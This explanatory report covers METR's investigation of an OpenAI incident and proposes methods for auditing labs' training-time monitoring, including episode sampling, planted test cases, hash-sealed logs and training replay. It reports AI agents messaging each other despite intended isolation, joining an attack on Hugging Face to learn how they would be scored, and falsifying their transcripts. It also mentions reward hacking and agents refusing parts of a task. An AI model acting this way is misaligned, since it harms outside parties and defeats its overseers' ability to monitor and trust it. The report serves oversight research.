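In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the evaluation would score them. OpenAI let two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigate, with Greenblatt working under contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026)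 reports what they found.

OpenAI had planned only the first visit, which lasted two days. It initially gave the team about 80 selected transcripts and a partial copy of the agents' messages. At the team's request, it then added about 200 transcripts and a much fuller copy of the messages, which arrived late on the last day. METR told OpenAI it could not draw confident conclusions because it didn't know how complete the data was.

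On the second visit, the team tested how complete the transcripts were by taking 100 random messages and searching the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack on Hugging Face, and the team found the writers of only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then invited the team back and provided 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search similar to one METR had proposed. Some of these were also in the earlier set.

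Using the new data, the team matched 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact actions that produced them, and traced six more to an agent in the set. METR concluded that these agents were responsible for well over 95% of the messages. That conclusion is slightly too confident for a sample of 100, since the 95% confidence interval for 99 successes starts at about 94.5%. But the data was clearly far more complete than before. The transcripts covered less of the activity itself, a bit over 90%, because many had gaps.

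This test is probably the most useful part of the investigation for future reviewers, because it let the team check the lab's selection of data rather than simply trust it. The team could do this because the messages and the transcripts recorded the same events. Neither record was perfectly reliable. The team found that agents had experimented by falsifying small parts of at least 7% of the transcripts, and it could not completely rule out more serious tampering.

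METR could not examine the model behind about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. METR therefore could not rerun the agents under different conditions to see what caused their behaviour. It also could not search OpenAI's infrastructure directly and had to request each dataset.

### AI as the investigator

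Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so METR had AI agents do most of the reading. It used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR checked some of the agents' work by hand but often had to rely on their conclusions.

Some of those conclusions were wrong. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and the team didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the team asked for a second review, another analysis agent suggested the first had made the behaviour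 sound too serious.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. METR did not catch the model lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed. The team could have reduced this risk by having a model from another developer repeat part of the analysis, if OpenAI allowed it. Lab monitors that use one model to summarise another's RL episodes have the same weakness, and a reviewer who relies on those summaries will inherit their mistakes.

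### Training was out of scope

OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions about events from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI had said publicly that agents were already using unsanctioned message boards during training in May, but METR could not investigate those earlier incidents, how the behaviour arose in training, or how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. An OpenAI researcher told METR that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they followed one another's instructions. Checking this was also out of scope.

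The day before the agreement, METR published its view of what a full investigation should cover. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, that includes whether specific RL runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR acknowledged that such an investigation could take weeks or months.

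Outsiders can't tell from the investigation whether OpenAI's monitors flagged the message boards in May or, if they did, what staff did about it, even though the investigating team had more raw material than any of METR's earlier reviews describe. This is the most important unanswered question for monitoring of training, because a warning that staff missed would call for a different fix than a monitor that never raised one.

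### What reviewers saw and what they were told

The table separates what METR's reviewers could observe from what they had to take from the companies.

| Review | Observed by the reviewers | Told by the company | Could not check or publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pilot report, 2025 | Full and redacted texts; sample data from alignment tests | Extent of pressure on the chain of thought; growth in computing power | Accuracy of the computing estimates; Anthropic's checklist answers |
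| Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report, 2026 | Full text; METR's own tests of the model | Scan failures on 4% of environments; problems with SHADE-Arena experiments | Some explanations that resolved METR's concerns |
| Anthropic's section on automated research, 2026 | Survey questions | Summaries of follow-ups with employees | The follow-up conversations |
| Pilot with four companies, 2026 | Behaviour and raw chains of thought of internal models | How staff used and monitored AI | Details that companies redacted |
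| OpenAI incident, 2026 | About 1,300 transcripts; messages between agents | That the transcripts were unredacted; that nothing critical was missing from late June and early July | The main model; events in training; the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems |

Almost everything reported about training comes from the companies' own statements. In its three reviews of Anthropic's reports, METR does not describe drawing its own sample of RL episodes, reading what graders received, or counting the alerts from training monitors. It therefore could not independently confirm figures like Anthropic's 0.06% for rewarded cheating.

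Statements to a reviewer are still better evidence than statements to the public. The reviewer can ask follow-up questions, compare answers from different people and notice when a number changes. Employees also have a reason to be careful if they know colleagues will read their answers. But staff can be wrong about their own training, as the Opus 4 correction shows, and a reviewer may not know which answer to challenge.

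### Reviewers' dependence on the labs

METR took no payment from OpenAI for the incident investigation, and its policy is not to accept payment for such work. It does accept free use of models, and says several companies have given it access and tokens for evaluations, research and engineering. METR raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*, so money is probably not the main source of pressure. Access is harder to replace, because only the lab can provide it.

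METR acknowledges that in the four-company pilot, the need for good relations influenced both the silent exit option and how hard it pushed back on redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. A commenter on the report wrote that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation".

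In the OpenAI investigation, METR wrote that it was also aware a harsh report might discourage labs from inviting investigators in future. It said this had affected some of its decisions about drafting and redactions, but it stood by its conclusions. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it also commented on the report's structure, emphasis and tone. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others.

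METR's published criticisms are more credible because these pressures gave it reasons to soften them. For the same reason, readers can infer little from the absence of criticism, particularly where a company could redact details or withdraw without notice. Some proposals would make access mandatory, which would weaken the labs' bargaining position. Until such a rule exists, reviewers can at least publish the terms of their access, as METR does, so that readers know which questions the lab did not allow.

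## What an audit of training-time monitoring would have to test

METR's reviewers mostly had to rely on what the labs told them about training. *Frontier AI Auditing* sets out how outsiders could get enough access to check for themselves. Some of its contributors have a stake in the idea because they work at METR, Apollo Research or other groups that might carry out the audits.

In an audit, as the paper defines it, independent outsiders check whether a company's safety and security claims are true and assess its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require deep, secure access to information the company doesn't publish. The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far readers can rely on an audit. The table shows what each level would mean for training records.

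| Level | Duration and rough cost | Training records the auditor sees | What the auditor still has to assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | The company's statements about training | The statements are true |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of training logs, some training data, computing records, records of incidents and escalations | The samples are representative and the company is not deceiving the auditor |
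| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Detailed logs and training data, with major runs visible as they happen | The auditor's own monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, backed by hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Nobody has an unknown way to evade the checks |

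The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It counts METR's review of Anthropic's pilot report among the first AAL-1 audits. An AAL-1 audit adds little to what a lab already publishes about monitoring, because the auditor mostly relies on the lab's own statements about training. Useful checks begin at AAL-2. The paper predicted that AAL-2 would become feasible by mid-2026 if companies invested in protecting their secrets and standardising methods.

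An auditor of training-time monitoring would have to test whether every training run passed through the monitor, whether the monitor catches planted cases, whether staff handled alerts as the lab described, and whether the published figures match the logs.

### Did every training run pass through the monitor?

An auditor would start by comparing the training code's record of how many episodes it used to update the model with the monitor's record of how many it read. Suppose a lab claims to monitor every episode. If its training code made 5,000 updates with 8,192 episodes each, it used about 41 million episodes. If the monitor's records cover only 40.1 million, about 860,000 are missing, or 2.1%. The auditor can then find out which environments the missing episodes came from and why the monitor didn't read them.

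The counts should come from separate systems, because a fault that stops a monitor can also stop the log that would have revealed it. This happened during the eleven months when Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers did not run on contractors' chats. Those classifiers guard against misuse and do not monitor RL, but an RL monitor could fail in the same way.

According to Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, as quoted by The Next Web, roughly 50,000 people vetted by outside vendors used Anthropic's models through its platforms for collecting human feedback. A setting that switched off both blocking and logging was meant only for internal use.

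An auditor could not have found the gap from the log of flags alone. Comparing the number of exchanges (about 133 million) with the number of times the classifiers ran (zero) would have made it obvious. A single test message asking for prohibited help would probably have revealed it too.

But the auditor would first have needed to know that the platforms mattered. Anthropic now writes that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", so an auditor who relied on that report for a list of systems would have missed them. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this kind of error "portfolio blindness", where an audit can be right about the system it examined but miss a riskier one elsewhere in the company.

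To avoid this, an auditor can build the list from records the company keeps for other reasons, such as which jobs ran on its computing clusters and which accounts could reach a model. A large job that used training hardware but isn't on the list of training runs needs an explanation. According to the paper, this sort of accounting is technically difficult, and an AAL-2 audit would probably miss undisclosed training runs, while an AAL-3 audit should find the major ones.

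Anthropic's later review of the contractor chats flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from its own teams and 378 from contractors whose job was to test the safeguards. Staff read only the remaining 62, plus 30 chosen at random from the testers' transcripts.

An auditor might ask staff to read more of the testers' transcripts. Anthropic concedes that one of the vendors could probably have hired a malicious person, and that a testing role would have been enough. If the 30 transcripts already read came from the 378, and none showed misuse, as many as about 34 of the 378 could still contain it, at 95% confidence. One person might be able to read all 378 in a week or two.

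An auditor should also find out which settings can switch off a monitor, who can change them, and whether anyone would notice. Anthropic acknowledges that its monitoring of internal use has some simple off switches. Mowshowitz argues that turning off a monitor should trigger a loud alarm. An auditor can test whether anyone notices by turning one off with the lab's permission, but without warning the staff on duty.

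Anthropic plans to gather logs of all its critical AI development in one place and have AI analyse them, which it calls "eyes on everything". This would make counts easier to compare. But if the central log takes its data from the monitors, it will have the same gaps as they do.

### How many episodes an auditor needs

With a complete list of episodes, an auditor can draw random samples. Accidental exposure of the chain of thought to graders is a good example, because the labs have published estimates of how often it happened. If an error affects a share $p$ of episodes, a random sample of $n$ episodes contains at least one case with probability

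$$1-(1-p)^n$$

At the original 8% rate for Mythos Preview, the chance that a sample of 100 includes at least one case is $1 - 0.92^{100}$, or over 99.9%. The table applies the same formula to other rates.

| Share of episodes affected | Chance that 100 random episodes include a case | Episodes needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8% (first figure for Mythos Preview) | Over 99.9% | 36 |
| 2.7% (Fable 5 and Mythos 5) | 94% | 110 |
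| 0.27% (Opus 4.8) | 24% | 1,100 |
| 0.1% (Anthropic's target) | 10% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% (upper estimate for Opus 4.6's first error) | 1% | 30,000 |

Sampling an error is useful only if the reader recognises it. Redwood Research's estimate that 100 samples would probably have exposed the 8% error assumed that the reader had been told to look for chains of thought in the grader's input. A reader checking whether the scores were fair could have seen the same text without recognising the error.

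A program can search all 30,000 grader inputs for text from the model's chain of thought, and people can read only a sample to look for cases the program might miss, such as a summary of the reasoning.

An auditor needs more episodes to confirm that a lab has met a target, such as Anthropic's 0.1%, than to find a common error. The auditor could check 3,000 random episodes and pass Anthropic only if none were exposed. But if the true rate were 0.05%, half the target, the sample would include at least one exposed episode 78% of the time, and Anthropic would fail. With 30,000 episodes, the auditor could allow up to 20 exposed episodes and still be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.1%. Anthropic would then pass about nine times in ten if its true rate were 0.05%.

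### Why the auditor should sample by environment

These calculations assume that each episode is an independent draw, but errors in training code tend to cluster. The 8% error affected only three kinds of task, and Anthropic traced the leak to several misconfigurations in the software behind its environments. Redwood Research guesses that many groups were building environments in parallel, that each could make the same mistake, and that nobody was responsible for checking them all.

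Suppose a lab has 1,000 environments, and one of them, which supplies 0.01% of all episodes, has a grader that always sees the chain of thought. An auditor who samples episodes at random needs about 30,000 of them for a 95% chance of finding the fault. An auditor who takes one episode from each environment needs only 1,000 and is certain to include the faulty environment.

If the fault affects only a share $q$ of the environment's episodes, a random sample of $m$ episodes from each environment will include an affected episode with probability $1-(1-q)^m$. If the fault affects half of the episodes, sampling five from each environment gives a 97% chance of including an affected one. This requires 5,000 episodes in total, far fewer than 30,000.

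The opposite mistake is to read many episodes from a few environments. If 10 of the 1,000 environments are faulty and the auditor picks 20 at random, there is only about an 18% chance that at least one of the 20 is faulty. Reading thousands of episodes from each of the 20 doesn't improve that chance.

An audit also has to sample from every part of the run, because the first Opus 4.6 error was concentrated near the end of training. Taking one episode from each environment in each of ten stages would give 10,000 episodes. This sample is good for finding faults, but it overweights rare environments, so the auditor has to reweight the results to estimate an overall rate.

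### Does changing the chain of thought change the score?

If a grader's input includes the chain of thought, the grader could have used it. To find out whether it did, Redwood Research proposes altering only the chain of thought in random episodes, keeping the actions and final answer the same, and scoring the episodes again. Any change in score beyond the grader's normal variation must then come from the altered reasoning.

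If the grader is ordinary code that gives the same result every time, a single score that changes when the reasoning is altered proves that the reasoning affects the score. A grading model may give slightly different scores to the same episode, so the auditor should also score unaltered episodes twice to measure that variation. Suppose repeated scores for an episode have a standard deviation of 0.2 points, and altering the reasoning lowers the score by 0.05 points on average. The auditor would then need about 250 pairs of scores for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. This test takes little compute because it doesn't require retraining a model.

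An auditor who only rewords the reasoning will pass a grader that ignores style but penalises any mention of cheating. The auditor should therefore also insert into it remarks that a lab would most want a model to keep making, such as "I could edit the tests" or a stated wish for power. This would address Redwood's worry that OpenAI's graders might have reacted to rare remarks of this kind.

Auditors can test the filters that labs apply to training examples the same way, by changing the reasoning in an example that passed and checking whether it still passes. A clean result would not rule out all pressure on the chain of thought, since training on outputs can change the reasoning even when no grader reads it.

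### Does the monitor catch planted cases?

An auditor can measure recall by putting known examples of misbehaviour into the monitor's queue and counting how many reach a person. The monitor's developers should not have seen these examples. The examples also have to stay out of training, or the model could learn from them.

The audit should test the full system. Anthropic's April test covered only one component of its RL monitoring, and such a test can be misleading, as the company's monitoring of internal use shows. According to Mowshowitz, the second stage of that system cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but on two sets of test cases it also discarded most of the real problems. Testing only the first stage would have made the system look much better at catching real problems.

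If an auditor plants 59 independent cases and the monitor catches them all, the auditor can be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of cases like them. The auditor has to run this test separately for each behaviour, because an average can hide a behaviour that the monitor always misses.

Getting realistic cases is harder than counting them. Anthropic's experimental model, which staff trained on 80 hackable environments, could supply some. An auditor could run it on ordinary training tasks and pass its episodes to the monitor without saying where they came from. Cases from environments Anthropic has withdrawn would also be realistic, but its staff already know about those hacks.

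The auditor should also write some new cases. *Frontier AI Auditing* takes this lesson from penetration testing, in which a company hires people to break into its own systems. Good testers combine small weaknesses in ways no checklist would include. An auditor might, for example, split a hack across several harmless-looking steps in a very long episode, then check whether the monitor's summary still mentions it.

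The paper also recommends that companies promise not to look at, keep or train on an auditor's tests without permission. Otherwise a lab could tune its monitor to the planted cases, making next year's recall figure a much less reliable measure of the monitor's performance. The auditor should also add harmless episodes, because a monitor that flags everything would have perfect recall.

### Did staff handle alerts as stated?

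Even a monitor that catches every problem achieves little if staff dismiss its warnings, as Anthropic's reviewers sometimes did. Anthropic says it is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. An auditor could test whether the tighter criteria work by giving a random sample of dismissed flags to new reviewers who don't know the original decision.

Suppose staff dismissed 8,000 flags in a year, and the auditor's reviewers look at 200 of them and conclude that 10 were real problems. That 5% rate suggests about 400 wrong dismissals in total, with a 95% confidence interval from about 190 to 720. The lab should be able to contest individual cases, since some disagreements will be about borderline behaviour, but the auditor should make the final decision.

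The auditor would then follow a sample of confirmed problems from the first alert to the fix. The sample could start with one from the August report. Webull described a bug in the training data that caused Mythos 5 to learn some undesirable behaviours that it was supposed to learn only to flag. Anthropic said it caught and fixed the bug during training. The records should show what alerted staff, when someone read the alert, how much training took place in the meantime, and whether the fix worked.

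An auditor could also start from problems that people found without the monitor. In another case from the same report, Claude agents refused parts of a task, and their operators didn't notice until a manual review three days later. The auditor would check whether a monitor had flagged the refusals during those three days. If so, the delay came from how alerts were handled; otherwise, the monitor needs work. The same check would show whether OpenAI had any warning of its agents' message boards in May.

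For each environment that Anthropic repaired during the April freeze, an auditor can search the training logs for episodes that used the repaired version before it passed the new review. Any such episodes would contradict the company's account. The auditor could also test the quality of the review by having a strong model spend a long time trying to hack a sample of the approved environments.

### Do the published figures match the logs?

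An auditor with the logs could fairly easily check Anthropic's figure of 0.06% for rewarded cheating by Mythos 5.1. If that figure is right, a random sample of 50,000 episodes from the same coding environments should contain about 30 cases. Finding exactly 30 would put the true rate between about 0.04% and 0.09%. If the true rate were ten times the reported one, the sample would contain about 300.

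If the auditor uses Anthropic's judge model and prompt, the check will catch counting mistakes but repeat any mistakes the judge makes. To test the judge's decisions as well, the auditor could use a different model and have people read everything it flags and a random sample of what it doesn't. The auditor could also replace vague phrases, such as "a significant fraction" of transcripts, with a percentage or at least a range that the lab is willing to publish.

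A figure that matches the logs can still mislead if the lab chose it because it looked better than the others. *Frontier AI Auditing* expects AAL-2 audits to catch such cherry-picking. The auditor would need to see the measurements that staff made but left out. According to The Next Web, Mythos 5 spent 24 minutes reviewing the August report with access to internal documents, code and chat channels, and judged one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". A human auditor with the same access and several months could check that judgement and tell readers how much the missing material matters.

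All four tests depend on logs that nobody has altered, and proving this takes separate technical measures.

### Objections to auditing

The paper estimates that an AAL-2 audit would cost at least $1 million, but describes this estimate as very uncertain. Much of the work would be computing. METR used about $400,000 of credits to analyse one incident, and an RL run produces far more text than METR analysed. But most of the tests need only samples, and some, like the search for the 8% error, would take only hours. A lab could run the routine checks itself and let the auditor repeat some of them.

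Cost is a bigger problem if only careful labs pay it, because they would fall behind competitors that skip the audit. This is a good argument for making audits compulsory for every leading lab. In other industries, similar requirements often came only after a disaster. For example, medicines did not need approval before sale until after a drug killed more than 100 people in 1937.

Training logs also contain some of a lab's most valuable secrets. To protect them, auditors can work at the lab's offices on computers that the lab monitors, and take away only counts and conclusions. Companies use similar arrangements in mergers, where a separate team reads confidential files and has no part in business decisions. Software that lets an auditor run tests without seeing the underlying data is less mature. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried it with the non-profit OpenMined, but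 only on small systems that were not in production. Under any arrangement, the lab shouldn't be able to watch the auditor choose tests, because the lab could then prepare for them.

If a lab still refuses access to something, the auditor should say so. The paper recommends treating an unjustified refusal as a reason for a worse conclusion, as financial auditors do. This would have helped readers of several METR reviews, who learned that METR could not check something but not how much that should count against the company.

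Few people understand RL at this scale, and many of them hold shares in the companies they would audit. The paper would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the lab. It would let other specialists take part if they disclose their shares, and let people who recently left a lab help with narrow technical questions. The shortage is less severe for monitoring because accountants could compare episode counts and trace alerts, which is close to what they already do. Experts in AI safety could then concentrate on planted cases and on judging the episodes themselves.

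How auditors are paid is the hardest of these problems to solve. Auditors who depend on a few large clients have a reason to please them, and the paper cites Enron and Wirecard as examples of the harm this can cause. Making the fee independent of the result helps, but the auditor may still want to be hired again. In other fields, rules often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. An auditor that worked only for the six companies in the White House accord, and was paid equally by each, would get about 17% of its fees from each company, which is above both thresholds.

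The paper calls for urgent research into other ways of paying auditors and would require them from AAL-3 upwards. One option is for labs to pay into a common fund and for an independent body to choose each lab's auditor, which would also stop labs from picking a lenient one. Until such an arrangement exists, auditors should at least publish their fees, contract terms and financial ties.

Audits can also turn into box-ticking. The paper partly blames the Boeing 737 MAX's problems on excessive self-certification, and warns that financial auditors can follow procedures closely and still miss a company-wide problem. A fixed set of four tests has the same weakness, because a lab could learn to pass them. Auditors should be free to change their tests and follow up on anything odd. They should also retest after major changes, since a recall figure for last year's monitor is weak evidence about a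 new one. Even if a lab passes, something may have gone wrong in training that the audit missed, so the audit report should state its level of assurance.

### Who could audit now

METR has more public experience of this work than any other outside group, but it needs labs' permission to do it. Anthropic said in August that it planned to work with METR on an independent review of that summer's security incidents. Those incidents happened during evaluations, so the review might not cover training.

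Government institutes don't need fees from labs. The UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models before release and found problems that developers then fixed. The UK institute already builds realistic simulations of cyberattacks, so it should be good at designing planted cases. *Frontier AI Auditing* doubts that governments can hire enough specialists or keep pace with the labs, and favors private auditors under public supervision. A government institute could still run the tests that private firms have the strongest incentive to soften.

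Six companies are due to hire auditors by 31 December, which is the most immediate opportunity for such an audit. If the auditors work at AAL-2, which takes months, results are unlikely before spring 2027. Each company could say much sooner whether its auditor may examine RL, choose which episodes to review, and publish without the company's approval. If a company rules out any of these, its audit will resemble the private reviews that labs already allow.

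Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, can require an outside review of the company's risk reports. It did not ask for one in August, and Mowshowitz thinks it should next time. A review that included the training logs would not require action by the White House, a new law or a change in how auditors are paid.

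## Technical records that could prove what was monitored

An auditor who receives monitoring logs months after a training run has to trust that nobody changed them. Staff could have removed an embarrassing alert, or a model could have interfered with the logs, as some of OpenAI's agents did with the transcripts that METR examined. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) warns that people can edit or regenerate ordinary training logs without leaving evidence. A lab can prevent undetected changes with little effort, but it has to start before anyone asks for the logs.

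### Sealing the logs

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short value, typically 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, a tiny change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. If a lab publishes a record's hash, it can't swap in a different record later. The published hash is called a commitment, and it doesn't reveal the record's content. The lab should add a secret random number to each record before hashing it. Otherwise, an outsider could guess a short record such as "no flag", hash the guess and compare it with the published hash.

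A Merkle tree lets a lab commit to a million records with one hash. The lab hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one value, the root, is left. With four records, the calculation is

$$h_{12} = H(h_1 \,\|\, h_2), \qquad h_{34} = H(h_3 \,\|\, h_4), \qquad R = H(h_{12} \,\|\, h_{34})$$

where $H$ is the hash function, $h_i$ the hash of record $i$, $\|$ means joining two values end to end, and $R$ is the root. To prove that record 3 was in the tree, the lab reveals the record, $h_4$ and $h_{12}$. The auditor calculates $h_3$, $h_{34}$ and $R$, and compares the result with the published root. Each doubling of the number of records adds only one hash to the proof, so a million records need about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

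Merkle trees are a mature technology. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses them to protect billions of certificates, according to *Right to History* (2026). They would also take a lab little computing time. If 10 million episodes average one megabyte each, a computer that hashes a gigabyte per second can hash them all in less than three hours.

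A lab could publish a new root every day, somewhere it can't edit later. If OpenAI had done this in May 2026, when its agents were already using message boards in training, an investigator could now ask for that month's alerts and check whether anyone had changed them since.

### Checking that the monitor ran

A lab can seal a false record as easily as a true one. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, deal with this problem for customers who pay another company to fine-tune a model. Their auditor reruns a random sample of the sealed work. A similar protocol for monitoring could have five steps:

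1. Before training, the lab commits to the monitor, including its weights, prompt and threshold for a flag.
2. During training, it commits to a record of each episode, with the transcript, the model version, the grader's input, the score and the monitor's full output.
3. After the lab has published the root, the auditor picks episodes using a public source of random numbers that nobody could have predicted.
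4. The lab opens those records, and the auditor checks them against the root. A missing record counts as a failure.
5. The auditor runs the committed monitor on the transcripts and compares its output with the records.

The lab must publish the root of its log before the sample is chosen, because a lab that knew the sample in advance could run the monitor on those episodes alone. It must also publish only one root for each period. Otherwise, it could prepare several logs and open whichever one suits the sample.

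Step 2 requires the monitor's full output because a lab could guess most of the verdicts. If the monitor flags 1% of episodes, a lab that never ran it and wrote "no flag" every time would be right 99% of the time. It could not guess a written summary or a precise score.

The auditor needs access to the monitor and the transcripts, both of which are confidential. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers the need for access to code a major downside of reruns. Confidentiality is a serious obstacle between rival governments, but a much smaller one for an auditor who works on the lab's own computers.

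### Why an honest rerun may not match

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the result back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. AI chips add many numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip, the software and how many requests the chip is processing together (the batch size).

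These differences can change what a model writes. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large Qwen model gave 80 different answers when sent the same prompt 1,000 times with random sampling switched off. A monitor could therefore flag a borderline episode in one run and pass it in the next.

One solution is to record more about the original run. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that reruns matched exactly when the chip type, software and batch size were the same. The exceptions were some compressed models whose software adds numbers in an unpredictable order. The chip type and software stay fixed, so the lab would mainly have to log the batch size as it changes.

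The other solution is to tolerate small differences. Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98% of tokens matched when both runs used the same random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. Their method could still reliably detect within 300 tokens that a provider had secretly used a heavily compressed model.

A tolerance would let a dishonest lab suppress some borderline flags, but the auditor can check the direction of the mismatches. If both runs use the same settings, rounding should turn a flag into a pass about as often as the reverse. If 40 verdicts differ, and 35 of those are passes in the lab's record but flags in the rerun, rounding is a very unlikely explanation.

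### Linking the log to the model

Rerunning the monitor doesn't show that the transcripts are genuine. A lab could delete a hack from a transcript before the monitor reads it, or train on episodes it leaves out of the log. To rule out both, an auditor has to connect the log to the trained model.

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way for a developer to prove that it trained a disputed model. The developer saves checkpoints and the data it used between them. A verifier then repeats some stretches of training and checks whether each one ends close to the next checkpoint.

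The test is weak because it only requires a result close to the saved checkpoint. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that many different checkpoints could fall within the tolerance, so passing shows only that the saved one is plausible. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) examines how a cheat could forge a proof with less computation than real training. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) describes further weaknesses, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed a robust version as an open problem.

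In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) tried to close two of the loopholes. A dishonest developer could start training from weights close to the finished model's, or craft data that pushes the model in a chosen direction. Their protocol prevents both by deriving the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the data itself. It also checks for memorization, which is strongest just after a model trains on the data. If a developer invents a checkpoint, the expected jump in memorization is missing.

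However, the protocol can miss small additions of data. It also does not apply to RL, where the model produces new data as it trains, so nobody can specify the data in advance.

Replay could still work for RL in principle. Once the lab has recorded the episodes and their scores, updating the model is an ordinary calculation that an auditor can repeat. Three projects from 2026 make such replays more practical, although none of them tested RL:

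- Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, pretrained a model so that anyone can replay any step on common hardware and get exactly the same result. They published all the data and a hash for every step.
- Xia and colleagues get exact matches on the same type of chip. They planted a false loss report, a false report of an update's size and a skipped update in a 100-step run. A random audit of ten steps found the false update size and stopped there, and targeted checks found the other two.
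- Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, allow for honest differences between chips by measuring them in advance. Their method caught all the attacks they tried, but it isn't designed to detect deviations small enough to stay within the tolerance.

In OVIG, each stretch of training must start from the checkpoint where the previous one ended, and the last checkpoint must match the delivered model. A similar chain would help expose missing episodes. If a lab trained the released model on episodes left out of the log, replaying the affected stretch from the logged episodes would produce a different model. An auditor who replays only a few stretches could still miss a short omission, and replaying even one step of a frontier run may take more hardware than the auditor has.

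The closest example from RL is the 32-billion-parameter model described in *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025). Outside contributors generated the episodes on their own computers, so the developers needed to check that the contributors had used the right model. Each computer produced a commitment to some of the model's internal activations, which a trusted computer checked by recalculating them. The checks were meant to catch contributors who cheated on the computation, not to detect whether the model cheated on its tasks.

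Karvonen and colleagues warn that checks on activations alone can't show that the model wrote the text, because a lab could cheat by running the right model on text from elsewhere. Fixing the random seeds in advance would help, because an auditor could then rerun the model and compare its output with the log. If the lab had deleted a hack from a transcript, the rerun would probably diverge from the log where the model began to write the hack. The auditor would still have to trust the log for the results of outside tools, such as the contents of a web page that has since changed.

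### Attested hardware and zero-knowledge proofs

Attested hardware could make the auditor's rerun unnecessary. Some chips can run a program in an isolated area with encrypted memory, then sign a statement identifying the program. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype that runs safety benchmarks on Llama-3.1 in this way. If a lab ran its monitor on such hardware, each verdict could carry a signature identifying the monitor and the transcript. The auditor would have to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that the lab can't break the isolation on machines in its own building. Su and colleagues consider attestation an incomplete safeguard because recent research has found that security risks remain.

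A zero-knowledge proof instead uses mathematics to let the lab prove that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing private inputs such as the model's weights. However, proofs of training are extremely slow. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system, Kaizen, that took 882 seconds per training step for a model with 10 million parameters. At that speed, 5,000 steps would take 51 days, and frontier models are far larger.

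Their own system avoids the problem by proving something narrower. The developer commits to a finished model, the auditor chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the model scores on it. The proof doesn't cover how the developer trained or monitored the model. A similar proof might work for a monitor's verdict, since a monitor is also a finished model. But the estimate of 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters covers only 512 tokens and comes from adding up tests of separate components. At the same rate per token, a transcript of 100,000 tokens would take about seven hours, and the true time would be longer because part of the work grows faster than the text. A lab might be able to prove a small sample of verdicts this way, but not millions.

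| Method | What it can show | Largest model tested | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of training data (Choi and colleagues) | The model trained on most of the stated data | 1 billion parameters | As little as 1.3% of the training compute |
| Exact replay on common hardware (Donaghy and colleagues) | A step produced exactly the stated result | 1.6 billion | Training about 5 times slower |
| Exact replay on matching chips (Xia and colleagues) | The same | 14 billion; 7 billion for a full audit | Training 13% to 50% slower at 7 billion |
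| Approximate replay (Su and colleagues) | A stretch of training gave roughly the stated result | 4 billion | 14.3% more computation |
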